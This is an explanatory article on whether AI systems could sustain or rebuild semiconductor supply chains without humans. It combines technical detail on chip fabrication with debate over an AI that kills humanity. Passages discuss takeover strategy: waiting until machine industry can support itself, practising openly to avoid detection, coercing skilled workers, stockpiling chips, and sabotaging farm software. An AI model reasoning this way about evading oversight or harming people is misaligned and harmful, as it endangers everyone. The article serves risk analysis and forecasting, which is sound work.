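# Semiconductor supply chains as a barrier to AI self-sufficiency

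## What an AI would have to keep running, and how its chips are made

A semiconductor supply chain is the sequence of mines, chemical plants, machine builders and factories that turns quartz and other raw materials into working computer chips. Large AI systems run on these chips, and people work at every stage of the chain. Researchers who study the risks of AI have therefore asked whether a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject, could keep its hardware working or make more without human industry. It could lose that industry because people stopped cooperating or because it had killed them.

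In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone called the "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She wanted a term less vague than "artificial general intelligence". A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

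The definition covers equipment as well as intelligence. A model might have the skill to run power stations and still not meet it, because people had never handed the stations over and there were too few robots when everyone died. In Cotra's account, an AI that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would cut off its own support, though she allows that an AI could take control of the world while still relying on human workers.

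Arguments about self-sufficiency often fail to distinguish four things: running existing chips, replacing those that fail, adding to the stock, and doing any of this without people. Running chips requires electricity, cooling and network connections for the installed base, meaning all working AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks). Replacing them is much harder. Failed processors aren't repaired transistor by transistor, so new ones have to come from a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon discs called wafers. Spare units and parts from partly failed servers would delay that need for a while. Adding to the stock takes more factories of the same kinds, and a fab that makes a hundred accelerators a month needs nearly the same range of machines as one that makes thousands. The large increase in difficulty therefore comes between running chips and making any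 at all.

At first, an AI could fit more copies on the same hardware by distilling itself into smaller models (training a small model to imitate a large one) or by making its code more efficient. Cotra expects these gains to run out, after which more copies would require more chips.

The condition about people applies to each of the other three. Running, replacing or expanding the hardware could take millions of workers, as it does today, or a few, or none, and only the last case meets Cotra's definition. She regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests tracking weaker ones by how many people an AI would still need and how skilled they would have to be. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, differ widely on that number. Lee thinks tens of millions of people would have to stay at work even if an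 AI directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough, alongside millions of robots.

### From quartz to a patterned wafer

How hard it would be for an AI to replace its chips and add more depends on how people make chips now. Rubin, the newest data-centre GPU from the American designer NVIDIA, for example, has 336 billion transistors on two dies, which are rectangles of silicon cut from a wafer. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, after the chips' first use. A transistor is an electrical switch, and the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows. Circuits of transistors do the multiplications and additions that make up almost all of a neural network's computation.

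The silicon starts as quartz. Furnaces use carbon to remove the oxygen, and chemical plants turn the crude silicon into a gas, distil it, and grow from it a solid called polysilicon, with impurities as low as about one atom in a billion. Crystal growers melt the polysilicon in a crucible, slowly draw out a single crystal, saw it into wafers, usually 300 mm across, and polish them. Cotra's list of tasks for a self-sufficient AI includes working specialised mines for high-purity quartz. That quartz is needed mostly for the crucible, which must not contaminate the melt; the silicon itself can come from more ordinary rock.

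The fab then repeats a cycle of steps on the wafer for each layer of the chip. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), written for ASML, a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, describes the cycle. One machine deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a material that reacts to light. Lithography then prints a circuit pattern on the resist with light or another beam. ASML's *Lithography principles* likens the equipment to a projector. Light picks up the pattern from a master plate called the mask, and optics shrink the image onto the resist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

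In the most common kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, and a developer washes them away to leave a stencil. Etching with chemical baths or reactive gases then removes the film wherever the stencil is open. For some layers, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to set how well it conducts, a step called ion implantation. The fab strips off the remaining resist and polishes the surface flat, because the next image would blur on an uneven one. The cycle then repeats, with the first layers forming the transistors and later ones the wiring that connects them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each of which must align with those beneath it to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*.

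Li counts thousands of steps in all, while ASML's overview gives hundreds, probably because Li divides the same work more finely. Either way, tiny error rates add up. If a process had a thousand steps and each spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37 per cent of the chips would survive.

Dust is one source of error. According to ASML, the standard in most chipmakers' cleanrooms is no more than ten particles between 100 and 200 nm per cubic metre of air, and none larger. A clean modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles per cubic metre. Robots already carry wafers between machines in the cleanrooms. Lee supposes that fabs have automated most of the routine work and keep people largely to fix the machines.

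Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of dies of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*). At an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of phone-sized chips of one square centimetre would have no defects, compared with about 45 per cent of accelerator dies of eight square centimetres. A 300 mm wafer holds only about sixty dies of that larger size, so fewer than thirty would be free of defects. Designers recover some of the rest by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

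A wafer can take up to three months to go through a fab, according to an interview that WIoT Group published, and ASML puts the time from design to mass production at up to four months. An AI that took over or restarted a fab would wait a long time for the first finished wafers, which it would need to confirm that the whole line still worked.

### Why features shrink, and what EUV adds

Chipmakers accept this difficulty because chips with smaller features do more calculation for the same energy. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or drains the capacitance of the next gate and the wire leading to it. This uses energy proportional to *CV*², where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires between them have less capacitance and can often work at a lower voltage. Because the voltage is squared, cutting it by a tenth saves about a fifth of the energy.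 Voltages have fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so each shrink now saves less energy than it once did.

Chip manufacturing methods are grouped into generations called process nodes, each named for a nominal size, such as 28 nm or 3 nm. The names stopped matching any real dimension long ago; the tightest wires in a "3 nm" chip are more than 20 nm apart. The leading edge is the newest node in volume production, currently the 2 nm node that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began producing in volume in 2025. Rubin is one generation behind, on a version of TSMC's 3 nm node called N3P, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Older nodes, called the trailing edge, are still heavily used. ASML's *The building blocks of technology* notes strong demand for chips made on its older lithography machines. Such chips regulate power and control motors in the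 equipment around an accelerator.

Tirumala and Wong (2024) gave the figures for four earlier generations of NVIDIA GPU in a talk at the Hot Chips conference. The power ratings below for Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. For Rubin, NVIDIA's datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance projections, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts.

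| GPU | TSMC process | Silicon area | Transistors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 21 billion | – |
| Ampere | N7 | 826 mm² | 54 billion | 400 W |
| Hopper | 4N | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 700 W |
| Blackwell | 4NP | over 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 208 billion | 1,000 W |
| Rubin | N3P | two dies of the largest printable size | 336 billion | 1,800–2,300 W |

From Volta to Hopper, the transistor count of NVIDIA's chips nearly quadrupled while their area hardly changed, because the transistors shrank. The area could not grow because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area of silicon in one shot, around 800 mm² according to Electronic Design's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell GPU*. Since Blackwell, NVIDIA has got around this constraint, called the reticle limit, by joining two dies.

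Power use has also risen, so the gain per joule is smaller than the gain per chip. In the low-precision number format that NVIDIA now promotes for training, it rates Blackwell at 10 petaflops and Rubin at 35 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). Given the power figures in the table, Rubin does roughly one and a half to two times as much arithmetic per joule. NVIDIA also claims up to ten times the throughput per unit of energy, but that figure is for a particular kind of work on a whole system, and much of the gain comes from faster memory and other design changes. Energy per calculation matters because power limits how many copies of an AI a site can run. An industry rebuilt to make chips with coarser features would get less computation from the same power station.

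The fineness of the pattern a lithography machine can print depends mainly on its light. Under the Rayleigh criterion, the smallest line width in a dense row of lines with equal gaps is *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light with an *NA* of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and at the usual *NA* of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nm. Fabs work somewhat above both limits.

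A fab can still print below 36 nm with DUV by taking several passes. It can print every second line, then print the lines between. Or it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line itself, which leaves two narrow lines in its place, and then repeat the process to get four. Every pass adds deposition and etching steps, takes time and creates another chance of misalignment. EUV prints many of these patterns in one exposure, although the tightest layers at the newest nodes may need two.

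EUV requires a more complex machine than DUV. Air and glass both absorb light at 13.5 nm, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors instead of passing through lenses as in a DUV system. To make the light, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma tens of thousands of times a second. Fabs use EUV for the layers with the finest features and DUV for the rest, so making a leading-edge chip requires both kinds of machine.

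### From die to data centre

After the last layer is finished, the fab tests each die with fine probes, and a diamond saw cuts the wafer apart. An ordinary chip then goes onto a small base that carries its connections, with a metal lid to spread the heat. An accelerator needs more elaborate packaging because of its memory.

To produce each word or fragment of a word, a language model has to read a large part of its stored parameters, and the processor sits idle while it waits for them. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, with vertical connections running through the silicon. Rubin has 288 GB of the current type, HBM4, in stacks twelve chips high. NVIDIA gives a peak rate of 22 terabytes a second, enough to read the entire memory in about 13 milliseconds. The memory chips require a different manufacturing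 process from the processor.

The wiring on an ordinary circuit board is far too coarse to carry that much data. In advanced packaging, manufacturers instead mount the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, often another piece of silicon, and fix that layer to the base. The same technique joins Blackwell's two processor dies closely enough for them to work as one chip, with a link that NVIDIA says carries 10 terabytes a second. A bad joint can waste good processors and memory, so manufacturers test before and after assembly.

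The finished module works only as part of a larger system. NVIDIA's main Rubin product is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, plus the switches and network chips that link them. Each rack contains 1,296 NVIDIA and memory chips, according to the datasheet. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, by the server maker 2CRSi, estimates that a rack uses 190 to 230 kilowatts or more. Air can't carry off that much heat, so liquid flows directly over the chips. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the coolant can enter as warm as 45°C, which often lets operators do without chillers. That leaves one less type of machine that could break down, but the system still needs pumps and outdoor coolers.

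NVIDIA has also tried to reduce the hands-on work. The rack's trays have no internal cables or fans, and a technician can swap a switch tray while the rack keeps running. The company claims that assembly and servicing are 18 times faster than with Blackwell. Health checks that used to take a machine offline for hours now run while it works. These changes would help a robot technician as much as a human one, provided that spare trays were available.

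The research institute Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. By 2CRSi's figures, that much power could run about 4,300 to 5,300 Rubin racks, or more than 300,000 GPUs, if nothing else drew on it. Epoch adds 14 per cent for cooling and other overhead and assumes the equipment runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average, so the site uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The site also has yearly costs for water, maintenance and wages, and it needs substations and fibre links to other data centres. Epoch assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid. To keep even one such site running, an AI would also have to keep a power grid running or build its own power plants.

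## The case that an AI without human industry would soon fail

Some writers conclude from these demands that an AI that wiped out humanity would soon stop working too. Jeffrey Heninger made this argument in a spring 2023 post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the likely effects of advanced AI. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had warned a year earlier that losing a conflict with a far more capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger pointed out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a world like today's, nobody would remain to run the power stations or make spare parts, so the AI would also have doomed itself, an outcome he called murder-suicide.

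The full argument has six steps, and evidence about the world bears on most of them.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI runs on hardware that wears out. | Empirical: failure records can settle it. |
| Only people can now run the industry that replaces the hardware. | Empirical, and true only until machines can do the work. |
| Much of the skill that this industry needs is unwritten. | Empirical, but hard to measure. |
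| An AI could not be confident of running the industry without practice. | Partly empirical: it depends on how well an AI handles unfamiliar physical work. |
| People would notice practice on that scale. | A prediction about people. |
| So an AI with long-term goals would not destroy the people it depends on. | A conclusion about the AI's choices, which assumes something about what it wants. |

### The hardware and the industry behind it

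Heninger puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. Other equipment could fail sooner, because a power grid has many parts that break, and people make and install the replacements. An AI would have to learn to make new chips before its existing ones failed, and better data on chip lifetimes would only change the estimate of how much time it had.

People run the chip industry today, and the disagreement is over how long an AI would take to do without them. The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that a superintelligent AI would need the human-run industry for at least 10 to 20 years. The essay cites the $20 billion to $40 billion and three to five years needed to build a leading-edge fab, and the 17 years and more than €6 billion ASML spent developing EUV lithography. It does not calculate its 10-to-20-year estimate from these figures. ASML's 17 years also included finding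 out whether EUV could work at all, which an AI copying an existing machine would not have to repeat. The figures are also for the most advanced chips, and an AI trying to survive might settle for worse ones.

The essay argues that an AI would depend on the whole economy, including chip workers. By its figures, a fab breaks even at about 70 per cent of capacity and can't last long below 50 to 60 per cent. If automation put huge numbers of people out of work, they would buy fewer phones and cars, and companies that sell specialised chemicals to several industries might close. An AI could then lose its suppliers without having attacked anyone. This argument is weaker, because companies need to make a profit but an AI that already controlled the factories could run them at a loss. It would still have to reopen or replace any supplier that had closed.

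Robots wouldn't easily solve the problem either, because they contain chips and motors. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* explains that the robots running the factories would depend on those same factories for replacement parts. An AI would need enough robots at the start to get the factories producing those parts before the first robots wore out. The article adds that even a machine civilisation that managed this could lose its power grids and electronics to a solar storm, with nobody left to restart them. It cites an estimate of 3 to 10.3 per cent per decade for a storm as strong as the one of 1859, and calls such a blackout almost certain over several centuries. However, those rates imply a 60 to 96 per cent chance of such a storm over three centuries, and an AI with that long to prepare could shield its equipment or store spares.

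### Skill that nobody has written down

Heninger claims that much of the knowledge behind advanced chips is tacit, meaning that people and teams hold it but have not written it down well enough for an outsider to use. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

*The Silicon Leash* compares TSMC with its South Korean rival Samsung, which buys the same lithography machines from ASML and, according to the essay, has a comparable research budget. In 2025 more than 90 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm chips worked, compared with about 50 per cent of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the gap to decades of accumulated experience, such as knowing that one machine runs slightly hot and how to compensate. The essay also notes that, even with everyone involved wanting the transfer to succeed, TSMC gave more than 600 American employees 12 to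 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan for its Arizona factory.

The comparison has weaknesses. Chipmakers keep their yields secret, so the numbers are analysts' estimates, and Samsung's 3 nm chips use a newer transistor design that is harder to make. More importantly, Samsung does produce working chips. At those yields, it needs about 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of good chips. That is a serious commercial handicap, but it would matter much less to an AI trying to survive. Samsung also has decades of experience, so its results are little evidence of how a complete beginner would do.

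In a June 2026 conversation with Cotra for the magazine *Asterisk*, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because it would have to relearn what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

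This is a guess about an event that has never happened. Lee's scenario is easier than an AI's would be in that billions of people, including engineers in related industries, would still be alive and the rest of the economy would still work. It is also harder in one way, because an AI could copy a skill to all its robots once one had learned it. Lee acknowledges that some AI system might already have the information by then, and Cotra expects companies to train AI on these skills because it would be profitable.

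### Practising without alarming anyone

Heninger accepts that an AI might be able to work out how to run the whole supply chain, but argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but people with such hands still take a long time to learn a trade. An AI that killed everyone first would depend for its survival on skills it had never tested.

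An AI could practise rebuilding itself first, but Heninger thinks people would detect this much more easily than deception. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, whereas a chip factory or a private power grid is difficult to hide. He adds that people might ask an AI to prove that it could rebuild itself, for instance by designing self-replicating spacecraft, which he considers an obviously dangerous request.

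The scale of the work also leads the physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, to doubt that an AI could prepare in secret. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. He thinks writers on AI risk too often treat the physical world as a chessboard, where the better player is sure to find a way to win.

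The weak point in this step is that people would have to not only see the practice but also recognise it as a threat and stop it. Companies are already trying to automate factories and build general-purpose robots because they expect to profit. An AI could learn most of what it needed by doing that work openly for satisfied customers.

The claim that an AI would want to practise is also in tension with the claim that people would catch it. Suppose an AI gave itself a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding the chip industry without practice and a 90 per cent chance with it. If it also saw a 70 per cent chance that people would discover the practice and shut it down, practising first would give it only a 27 per cent chance of success, slightly worse than trying without practice. The argument therefore works only if the AI has a third option, which is to leave people alone and pursue its goals in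 a world they still run. Whether it would choose this depends on how much of what it wanted it could get there, and on whether it expected people to let it keep running.

Heninger also considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the people with the right skills until it had learned those skills. He thinks it could if it got all of them to cooperate, but they live in many countries with different politics, and winning them all over seems much harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group. He doesn't discuss whether an AI might need only some of them, working under its direction.

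One reader agreed that an AI would need a habitable, human-run world for some time, and found it an interesting question how long, but objected that Heninger had made no effort to think from the AI's perspective. The reader argued that Heninger had overstated the difficulties by missing partial solutions that would be obvious to someone who imagined being the AI and tried to solve its problems. The complaint is fair, since the post is short and mostly lists obstacles. It doesn't consider, for example, that an AI could gain time by stockpiling spare chips before acting.

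The post also appeared on the forum LessWrong under the title *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). Another reader there thought the scenario contradicted itself, because an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence already, or would at least foresee the problem. This objection assumes that the ability to destroy and the ability to manufacture develop together, but they may not, since killing people could require far fewer skills than making chips. The same reader admitted that today's AI systems are superhuman at some narrow tasks and fail at others in ways no person would.

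### Lee's forecast

Lee gives AI less than a 10 per cent chance of becoming fully self-sufficient within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never doing so. His median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become fully self-sufficient within ten years.

Lee's forecast relies mainly on his experience of reporting on robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still far from universal. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make them reliable, the people needed to maintain them and thin profit margins.

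Lee's other example is Waymo's self-driving cars. He says their software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and observers thought they could extrapolate to 99.99 per cent, but the timing proved very hard to predict. The technology now works, but Waymo still needs years to build up its fleet. Lee expects the same of humanoid robots. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired copies.

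Tasks that robots cannot do are a bigger problem for a self-sufficient AI than for a business. A company whose robots do 99 per cent of the work can hire someone for the rest. If making and powering chips involved 10,000 distinct tasks and robots could do 99 per cent of them, 100 tasks would still need a person, and leaving any one undone might stop production. Lee adds that such tasks are scattered around the world, so a mine in Chile would need somebody in Chile.

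Starship and Waymo are evidence about how quickly companies adopt robots, which isn't quite the same as how quickly an AI could build them. Low margins and slow regulators delayed both companies but wouldn't hold back an AI that already controlled a country's factories, though reliability and repair would still be problems. Lee's examples are better evidence that AI won't become self-sufficient through ordinary business in the next few years than that an AI in control of the economy would need 50 years to get there.

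### When the order of events decides the outcome

Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. It follows human industry (*H*), machine industry that needs no people (*M*) and working computing hardware (*C*), each on a scale from 0 to 1. With simplified symbols, the equations are:

d*H*/d*t* = *rH*(1 − *H*) − *DH*

d*M*/d*t* = *bCS*(1 − *M*) − *wM*

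d*C*/d*t* = *k*(*S* − *C*)

Here *r* is the rate at which human industry recovers, *D* is how strongly the AI disrupts it, *b* is how fast the AI can build machine industry, *w* is how fast that industry wears out, and *k* is how quickly computing hardware responds to changes in its support. *S* is the industrial support available to the AI from people or machines. Machine industry, *M*, adds little to *S* until it nears a threshold at which it can largely replace human industry.

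If *D* stays constant and below *r*, human industry settles at a lower level, 1 − *D*/*r*. If *D* is larger than *r*, human industry shrinks towards zero. An AI whose machine industry was still far below the threshold would then lose its support, and its computing hardware would decay. Because new machine industry depends on *C* multiplied by *S*, construction would slow sharply while existing machines kept wearing out, so machine industry would collapse along with human industry and computing hardware.

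The model also has a setting for how long the AI waits. If the AI waits until machine industry is mature, it can destroy human industry and survive. Korhonen chose the parameter values for illustration and says that the model is not a forecast, so it can't show which outcome is likely. It does show that, under Heninger's argument, an AI has a reason to wait only until machine industry can support itself.

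### The harm that dependence would not prevent

The Live Science opinion article *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* suggests that a true superintelligence might recognise that it and humanity depend on each other, and that destroying its industrial support would be self-defeating. This reasoning would protect people only from an AI that cared about its future and judged its situation correctly.

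Heninger is unsure whether a transformative AI would have long-term goals. An AI without them would have no reason to care about running out of chips in five years. He notes that it would also have less reason to kill everyone, because the usual argument for that danger is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a motive to seize resources. But he points out that it might still do so, since some people kill others and then themselves.

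An AI could also have long-term goals but misjudge how much it depends on human industry. Another LessWrong reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the reader's example, a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone instructed an AI agent to destroy humanity, plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computers, communications and power to cause a disaster. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the right people, but nobody answers, and it eventually breaks down. This AI would be weaker than the one Yudkowsky described, so people might face it sooner.

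The economics writer Noah Smith accepts much of the argument that AI depends on human industry, but he still worries about human extinction. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026), he argues that AI won't be self-sufficient soon, because robots are still rudimentary and AI will need people to act for it in the physical world for years. AI systems would also need improvements such as long-term memory before they could survive alone.

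Smith is more afraid of ways of killing people that don't require an AI to run anything afterwards. For example, AI may soon write almost all the software that runs farm machinery, and if an AI disabled that software, people would begin to starve within weeks. This is not Smith's greatest fear, because many companies make AI systems and people could probably ask a different one to repair the damage. He most fears a terrorist who uses AI to design deadly viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them. Because a human would choose the goal, the AI's need for chip factories would not prevent the attack.

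## The case that an AI could automate or rebuild the supply chain

Some writers accept that AI now depends on human industry but doubt that the dependence will last, or that losing that industry would be fatal to an AI. Ajeya Cotra expects machines to take over the chip industry while people are still alive and paying for the change. Others think an AI that lost human industry altogether could slowly rebuild what it needed from salvage.

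### Automation while people are still here

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and that one is more likely than not within ten. She says the longer forecast would mean that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries.

Cotra's main reason is profit. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she expects AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build their machines to race to let it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, since the AI industry isn't heavily regulated and adopts new technology readily. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could move into its business. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the chain by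 then, so companies could fit the newest ones into existing routines. Cotra calls the length of this delay an open research problem, so her estimate of a couple of years is a judgement.

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee questioned whether a fab would gain much by removing its workers. It would save thousands of salaries, but if the machines ran no faster, the owner would earn only a little more. He thinks most routine work is already automated and the remaining work is mainly repair, which requires night shifts and knowledge that is hard to find in America. Cotra replied that the money would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and the moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that attempts to build fabs in the United States run short of trained people. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but suspected that unwritten expertise was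 the bottleneck.

If he is right about that, companies have an even stronger reason to teach the expertise to machines. Lee accepted that they will try, but he and Cotra disagree about how hard it will be. Cotra thinks companies could train AI on the most valuable fab tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results, and that a generally capable AI could learn other tasks by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. But trial and error is slow in a fab. Some faults show up only in finished chips, and a wafer can take up to three months to process, so an AI might get only four rounds of correction a year on those faults, however many experiments it ran in parallel.

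Collier also asked about the thousands of components further up the chain, which companies have less reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work. She compares it to the history of software. Programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, then developers trained one kind of model on very broad data, and it learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast AI could expand physical industry, helps to explain a weakness in this comparison. People have left a huge written record of their mental work, but data on physical work is expensive to collect.

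### Robots that could keep a fab running

Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason humanoid robots are not yet useful. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, so better software would have robots to run on. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which matters when a technician handles a delicate part. He worries even more about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wore out every week, the robot wouldn't be worth using.

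Cotra asked whether forecasters should simply extend the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing growth is very predictable once it starts, but that repair would remain a separate problem.

The timeline depends heavily on when that growth starts. Suppose companies made 10,000 capable and durable robots in the first year, doubled production every year, and lost none to wear. The total would reach about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little more than 13, and a billion after about 17. That fits Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to reach a fleet of that size, so he isn't assuming unusually slow growth. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Ten million robots working around the clock could cover the shifts of about 30 million people, so her ten-year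 forecast is possible on these numbers, but only if the doubling begins almost at once with robots that can do the work.

Cotra and Lee both said what would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots produced. In 2025 Google DeepMind showed general-purpose robots coping with small disturbances in their surroundings, and she would push her forecast back if that technology stagnated for the next few years. She would also like someone to map how much of the work at TSMC and in power production is now automated, and to track how many people AI still needs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since engineers could redesign equipment with bigger knobs.

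Cotra and Lee would interpret some evidence differently. If fabs employed far fewer people because they had bought more specialised machines, Cotra would think her forecast was coming true. Lee also expects this, with robots doing 95 to 99 per cent of each job and people doing the rest, but he would conclude that people were still essential.

Cotra's later post in *Planned Obsolescence* names three stages of automation. In every major industry today, output would fall to zero without people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could first produce anything without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people would, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. A barely self-sufficient AI would need something like adequacy across the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants.

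She thinks AI is already close to adequacy in AI research and could reach parity about two years after adequacy, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including semiconductor manufacturing, from far less data. She expects that automating the chip industry would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough actuators (motors, arms and other parts that move things). Lee's objections about repair and scattered tasks mostly apply to that last step.

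Cotra says that nobody may notice when AI becomes just capable enough to do AI research without people, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it. The same would probably be true of chipmaking, which complicates her plan to track how many people AI needs. A fab might keep a thousand workers because they made it more profitable, even though it could run poorly without them.

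### Forethought's three stages

In a note it calls rough, Forethought describes what could follow if robots started building the factories that make robots. It calls this process an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs each human worker in real time through cameras and microphones and coordinates large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with output roughly doubling from better individual work, tripling from better-run firms, and doubling again as office workers move into manual jobs. By the end of this stage, an AI would control a bigger economy but would still need human workers. Fabs would probably gain less than the average factory, because they already run their expensive machines day and night.

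Fully autonomous factories come next. Forethought doesn't expect any single robot to copy itself. Instead, a large set of factories would make parts for one another's machines until, together, they could reproduce the whole set. It uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take:

- American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, which implies that the stock could double in roughly two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI would cut this to a year or less.
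- A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do about $240,000 of work a year at American wages and might cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, however, and after adjusting for this and for cheap AI labour, Forethought again arrives at about a year.

Elsewhere the note gives "a few years", which is probably the safer estimate. Both methods rely on averages, which fit chip factories poorly. According to *The Silicon Leash*, a leading-edge fab takes three to five years to build. Even if an AI started many at once, none would produce chips for the first few years unless the AI could build them much faster than people do. Forethought concedes that if one kind of equipment improved more slowly than the rest and had no substitute, it could hold back the whole expansion.

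The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Forethought cites fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, as evidence that such machines might eventually multiply as quickly. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could design a tiny machine that makes computers.

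### Rebuilding from salvage

An AI could not rely on robot factories if it lost human industry before they were built. In the LessWrong post *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that a small team might one day create a superintelligent AI quite suddenly and with very little compute, the amount of calculation that available chips can perform. He guesses that an AI could match a person's abilities and speed on something like one gaming GPU. Such an AI might appear while people still did nearly all the physical work.

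In the discussion of the post, a reader argued that robots and solar-powered chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Whenever the robots bring back another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair each other. Byrnes asked what exactly would break within weeks or months.

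Byrnes granted that an AI would take a long while to be able to run a semiconductor supply chain, but thought it would have as much time as it needed. He pointed out that solar cells can work for 30 years and that GPUs reportedly last for decades, particularly if their owner keeps them clean and cooler than the manufacturer requires. Robots could find decent GPUs in houses on every street and, he thought, hundreds of millions more in data centres. Students have built $20,000 fingerless robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

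An AI trying to rebuild the supply chain would have until its last usable chip failed. It could extend that time by leaving most of its chips switched off as spares, which a company trying to earn money from them wouldn't do.

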